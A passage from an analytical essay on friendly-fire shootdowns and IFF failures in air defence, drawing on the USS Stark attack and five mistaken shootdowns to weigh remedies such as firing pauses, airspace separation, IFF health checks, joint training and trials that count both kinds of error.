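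That point depends on the balance of forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths, and in many of the incidents a unit fired quickly although it was in no imminent danger. The Office suggested that a force with clearly better weapons and sensors could accept stricter rules. But it noted that slower fighting in each battle might have spoiled the wider plan to surround the Iraqi army.

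### What the attack on USS Stark shows

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf. Stark's crew never fired a weapon, and 37 of them died when both missiles hit. Iraq was at war with Iran but not with the United States, and the ship was in international waters outside both countries' declared war zones. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with most of its opinions and recommendations blacked out.

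The crew knew what the aircraft was. An American early-warning aircraft had been tracking it, and the destroyer USS Coontz repeatedly reported by radio that it was Iraqi and flying a "ship attack profile". The inquiry's timeline shows how the crew used this warning time. The range at the first launch comes from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

| Local time | Distance of the jet | What happened |
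|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles | An operator asked to send the standard warning, and the tactical action officer said, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 32.5 nautical miles | The jet turned toward the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed |
| 21:07 | 22.5 nautical miles | The jet fired its first missile, and the officer noticed the turn |
| 21:08 | Not stated | The ship sent two radio warnings, and the jet fired its second missile |
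| 21:09 | About 10 nautical miles | The first missile hit, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later |

The tactical action officer, who was in charge of the control room, had assumed the jet would fly past. The weapons control officer's position was vacant when the attack run began, and the Phalanx gun stayed on standby throughout.

The attack is strong evidence that inaction can be deadly, but weak evidence about IFF. An Iraqi jet could not have answered an American challenge, and the crew did not need its silence to identify it. They misjudged the pilot's intent. The rules of engagement did not force them to wait. The rules stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and called for ships to respond in graduated steps. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the inquiry judged the rules sufficient for Stark to warn the jet and, if it ignored the warning, to defend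 itself before being hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes a similar conclusion about the ship's weapons.

A rule of firing on every such jet would have done serious harm. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 similar Iraqi missions in the previous nine months, which struck 40 ships, so at most about one mission in eight hit a ship. None had hit an American warship. Iraqi aircraft also flew over American ships every day, and the United States was in practice supporting Iraq in the war.

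The crew of the destroyer Coontz had shown an alternative three days earlier. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned toward the ship. The pilot may not have intended to attack, so this doesn't prove that the response deterred him. But these steps made the ship ready to fire while the crew was still finding out whether they needed to.

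The American commander in the Gulf, Admiral Bernsen, tried to guard against both failing to fire on an attacker and firing on the wrong aircraft. *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (The Press, 1987) reports that he told his ships to defend themselves, left the rules unchanged, and added, "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately." The Navy had modified the rules by the time Sharp finished the Stark inquiry on 12 June. Less than 14 months later, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 in the same region. General Crist and Admiral Crowe endorsed both the inquiry into Stark's failure to fire and the later one into Vincennes' decision to fire.

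### The case for waiting for a second sign

The alternative is to leave a silent contact "unknown" until independent evidence suggests that it is hostile. In the earlier example, where 90% of contacts are friends and 6% of those friends stay silent, a silent contact has a 65% chance of being an enemy. A second sign that is five times as common among enemies as among friends raises this to 90%. Waiting for that sign before firing reduces the share of shots fired at friends from about one in three to one in ten.

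The second sign has to be independent of the first, so another battery's hostile label adds no evidence if it is based on the same missing reply.

The record of past shootdowns supports waiting. In all five with detailed public accounts, somebody other than the shooter already knew that the aircraft was friendly or civilian:

- **Tornado ZG710, 2003:** air traffic control had cleared it to land, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education.
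- **Lieutenant White's F/A-18, 2003:** an early-warning aircraft had reported it as friendly.
- **The Super Hornet shot down by USS Gettysburg, 2024:** its crew had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, according to Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*.
- **Iran Air 655, 1988, and Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020:** civil controllers were handling both flights.

These cases are a biased sample, because a list of mistaken shootdowns leaves out attackers who got through while a crew waited. Waiting helps only if information identifying the aircraft can reach the crew, and it did not reach the crew that shot down flight 752 before they fired.

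Assuming hostility is easiest to justify for a short-range weapon such as Phalanx, used as a last resort during an attack. Few friendly aircraft need to fly straight at a warship at very close range, no other defence remains, and there is no time to call anyone. The assumption is hardest to justify for a long-range missile fired at a single contact while many friendly aircraft are returning. A commander can therefore apply it to the last few kilometres and require more evidence farther out. Friendly aircrews then need to know where the inner zone begins, and helicopters landing on the ship must be exempt.

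### Tighter orders and a required pause

When enemy aircraft are few, a commander can order weapons tight and keep silent contacts at "unknown", so that crews may not fire at them. This has almost no drawback until enemy aircraft appear, when the order has to change quickly. Its weakness is that crews may still fire in self-defence. According to The Cove, the battery that shot down ZG710 was already at weapons tight, but this did not protect the Tornado because the computer had labelled it a missile. A tighter order therefore needs stricter criteria for classifying contacts as missiles. The article also recommends adjusting the orders of a battery that has lost its links to other units.

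A required pause before firing deals with the missile label more directly. The computer can calculate the last moment to launch an interceptor and still stop the target, and show the crew a countdown to it. The crew uses that time to find a second source or see whether the track starts to behave like an aircraft.

The main cost is the loss of a second shot. Suppose an interceptor hits 80% of the time, and a crew that fires at once can fire again after a miss. It stops 96% of attackers. A crew that waits until only one shot is possible stops 80%. If the pause also lets the crew recognise half of the friends, the results for 100 silent contacts are:

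| Enemies among the contacts | Rule | Friends shot down | Enemies that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fire at once | 48 | 2 |
| 50 | Pause | 20 | 10 |
| 90 | Fire at once | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 90 | Pause | 4 | 18 |

With equal numbers of friends and enemies, the pause saves 28 friends and lets through 8 more enemies, so it is worthwhile unless missing an enemy is more than 3.5 times as bad as losing a friend. With 90 enemies, it saves fewer than 6 friends and lets through about 14 more enemies, so it is worthwhile only if losing a friend is at least 2.6 times as bad as missing an enemy. A pause that makes sense on an ordinary patrol can therefore be a mistake during a raid.

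A pause also fails if the crew uses it to repeat a useless check. The Cove reports that the Patriot crew challenged ZG710 again before firing and that three minutes passed between the missile classification and the aircraft's destruction. The interval was shorter aboard Gettysburg. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer whose chronology draws on the redacted Navy investigation, puts the detection of the two jets at 23:23 Zulu and the radio report of the first engagement at 23:24. The crew would have had time for one call to the carrier if they had known whom to ask.

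### Separate airspace and return routes

Planners can prevent some identification problems by keeping friendly aircraft out of the areas where missile crews may fire. An unexpected aircraft in one of these zones is then more likely to be hostile, so the crew can rely less on IFF. But friendly fighters cannot chase an attacker into the zone and may have to fly farther to get home.

Separation is least practical around an aircraft carrier, where the jets must land close to the ships that defend it. Separation also requires everyone to know the boundaries. According to Shukla, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, with nothing on joint engagement zones or the ranges at which fighters should hand targets over to missiles. Controllers aboard the carrier directed the fighters, while Gettysburg ran missile defence. Shukla argues that one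 authority should run both airspace control and air defence, which would make such gaps less likely but put more work on a single headquarters.

Return routes are easy to set up, but they make returning aircraft more predictable and protect an aircraft only if the shooter can check its track against the route. ZG710 was following the published measures, but the battery lacked the communications equipment to compare its track with them.

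A simple improvement would be for approach controllers to report every returning aircraft to the ships and batteries it will pass. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the cruiser's crew would then have known that at least one jet had not yet landed. The crew would still have had to match the report to a track, which is harder when several aircraft return at once.

### Better evidence about the contact

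The Mode 5 final challenge takes only a few seconds and a brief radio signal, but it needs a powered transponder. It probably would not have saved ZG710, even if Mode 5 had been in service in 2003.

Radar signatures and camera images don't depend on a transponder. They usually show an aircraft's type rather than its side, but in all five shootdowns the crew was wrong about the type. Four crews took an aircraft for a missile, and the fifth took an airliner for a fighter. A sensor that could reliably distinguish between airliners, fighters and missiles would have addressed each of these mistakes, even if it could not recognise nationality.

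A sensor that recognises aircraft by their features needs a good library of examples, a clear view and enough time. Cloud can block a camera's view, and an aircraft flying straight toward the radar may show few distinctive features. Recognising an aircraft also doesn't reveal its intent. The crew of USS Stark knew the approaching aircraft was Iraqi but did not expect it to attack.

Shared tracks give a crew the benefit of other units' sensors and knowledge. They might also have helped ZG710 because, according to The Cove, the lead Tornado had a working IFF. If the battery had known that the two aircraft were flying as a pair, the leader's reply could have cast doubt on the classification of the second as a missile. Sharing tracks requires compatible equipment, constant radio traffic and skilled staff to resolve conflicting tracks. A wrong label can also spread to every unit on the network,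 so each track should carry a record of who identified it and how.

### Telling the crew when IFF is unreliable

A crew can correct for a faulty IFF system only if it knows about the fault. Shukla reports that the watch officer's log aboard Gettysburg recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown, or one every 2.2 hours. In the last five hours before it, there were five failures and resets. Nobody reported them upward, although the strike group's standing orders required every American ship to have fully working equipment.

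A ship can check its IFF equipment in the background by comparing IFF results with friends whose positions it already knows from another source. Suppose there are eight such friends, and each has a 6% chance of failing to give a usable reply when the equipment is working and a 40% chance when it has a serious fault. If failures are independent, a warning triggered by three or more failures would catch the fault about 68% of the time and give a false alarm in about 1% of checks on working equipment. Lowering the threshold to two would catch the fault 89% of the time but raise the false alarm rate to 8%.

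The check needs a source that doesn't share the fault. On Gettysburg, Link 16 was also failing, so the crew would have needed its own helicopter or a list from the carrier. A crew that saw eleven IFF warnings a day might also switch them off. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that an operator aboard Stark had switched off the audible missile alarm because it sounded too easily and distracted him. A permanent line on the display, such as "3 of 8 known friends not replying", would be harder to dismiss than a repeated alarm and more informative than a red light.

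The next step is to change the firing rules when IFF degrades. The Air Land Sea Application Center's 2002 procedures for unreliable Mode 4 still required the commander to learn of the problem and choose a response. According to Shukla, Gettysburg's strike group used "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless a superior stops them. He argues that this suits a force whose systems all work, but that the known faults required tighter control, which nobody imposed.

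When the health check fails, the software could automatically stop counting silence as evidence of hostility, return tracks that it had labelled hostile on that basis to "unknown", and require one outside check before a launch. This fallback would not depend on someone noticing the failure. The crew should be able to see the change and override it, and the system should alert the rest of the force.

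One objection to stricter firing rules after an IFF fault is that the fault may come during an attack. If Gettysburg had applied such rules for two hours after each fault, and the faults had come at regular intervals, the ship would have spent about 90% of the previous week under them. Its strike group was shooting down real missiles on the last evening of that week. This fallback should therefore still allow a crew to engage a track that other evidence, such as a radar signature or an observed launch, shows to be a missile. An enemy who could disrupt IFF might also trigger the fallback deliberately, so commanders would have to limit how much it weakens the defence.

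### Joint training

Any remedy that uses a phone call, a route or a shared track depends on people who have practised using it. Shukla quotes the investigation's finding that Gettysburg was with its strike group for only 23% of the flying days in the first three months of the deployment. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's air-defence briefing for that night, and the briefing had not reached every unit involved.

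An Army analysis of 58 direct-fire incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, attributed 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentification and 19% to inexperience. These were ground incidents, so the percentages don't transfer to air defence, but they are a reason not to spend the whole budget on identification equipment.

Training can also make the problem worse if it rewards only speed. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who thought the simulated air battles were unrealistic, with so much happening at once that soldiers learned "just to react". After the 1991 war, the Army began occasionally placing stray friendly vehicles in exercises so that soldiers could practise not shooting. An equivalent air-defence exercise would include friendly aircraft with dead transponders, late airliners and faults in the crew's own display.

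Joint training requires time at sea, flying hours and longer postings. According to an article in The Cove, Australian crews will probably need several years to become expert on a new missile system, which conflicts with the army's habit of moving soldiers between jobs. Joint training also loses its value when ships join a strike group shortly before combat or when the trained crew leaves.

### Which remedy could have stopped which shootdown

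The table applies each remedy to the five shootdowns. The entries are inferences from the published accounts, not investigators' findings. "Unknown" means the accounts do not describe how IFF worked in that case. The last column shows whether the remedy would slow the response to a real attack.

| Remedy | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 | Iran Air 655 | Flight 752 | Slows fire at an attacker? |
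|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tight | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, against aircraft |
| Pause or second source | Probably | Probably | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Separate airspace | Probably | Perhaps | No | No | Probably | No |
| Return routes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Final IFF challenge | No | Unknown | Perhaps | No | No | Slightly |
| Radar signature or imagery | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Slightly |
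| Shared tracks | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| IFF health display | Perhaps | Unknown | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Automatic fallback | Perhaps | Unknown | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| Joint training | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

Weapons tight fails in every column because four of the crews believed they were stopping a missile or defending themselves, and the operator fired at flight 752 without the order his rules required. For that flight, "separate airspace" means closing the airspace to airliners. The pause has the clearest drawback but also the best record, although it rates only "perhaps" for Iran Air 655 because the crew already had contrary evidence and explained it away.

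The losses of 2026 are missing because their causes are not public.

### Trials that count both errors

A remedy can do well in a trial that tests only part of the problem. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy tested an Aegis cruiser and one of Stark's sister ships against simulated Exocets off Puerto Rico three days before the attack on Stark. Later reports rated the defences "adequate", although the ships at times lost track of the missiles. As the Institute describes it, the trial tested whether ships could detect and track missiles. It did not test whether a watch officer would act in time on an ordinary evening, or whether the same crew would hold fire on a friendly jet.

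The Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software came closer to measuring this trade-off, because crews could shoot friendly aircraft in it. Hawley concludes that they still did so too often, but he gives no rate to compare with the number of attackers stopped. He also reports that the testers treated the soldiers' performance as secondary and assessed it mostly with questionnaires. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's known classification errors, and its tests never checked that assumption.

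An invented trial shows why both counts matter. Crews using two different rules each face 200 friends and 50 attackers.

| | Friends shot | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: silence means hostile | 8 of 200 (4%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Rule B: wait for a second sign | 2 of 200 (1%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

If 900 of the next 1,000 contacts are friends, rule B saves 27 of them and lets through 6 more attackers than rule A. If only 500 are friends, it saves 15 and lets through 30 more attackers. In both situations, rule B looks better if a report gives only the number of friends saved, and worse if it gives only the number of attackers let through.

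The trial would also have to be larger than this one, because a difference between two and five missed attackers could easily be due to chance. The air-defence testbed that Logicon described in 1983 was meant to record what crews did with every contact, so it could in principle have produced both columns. A modern version would repeat the same raids with and without each remedy and keep the crews from knowing how many contacts were friendly.
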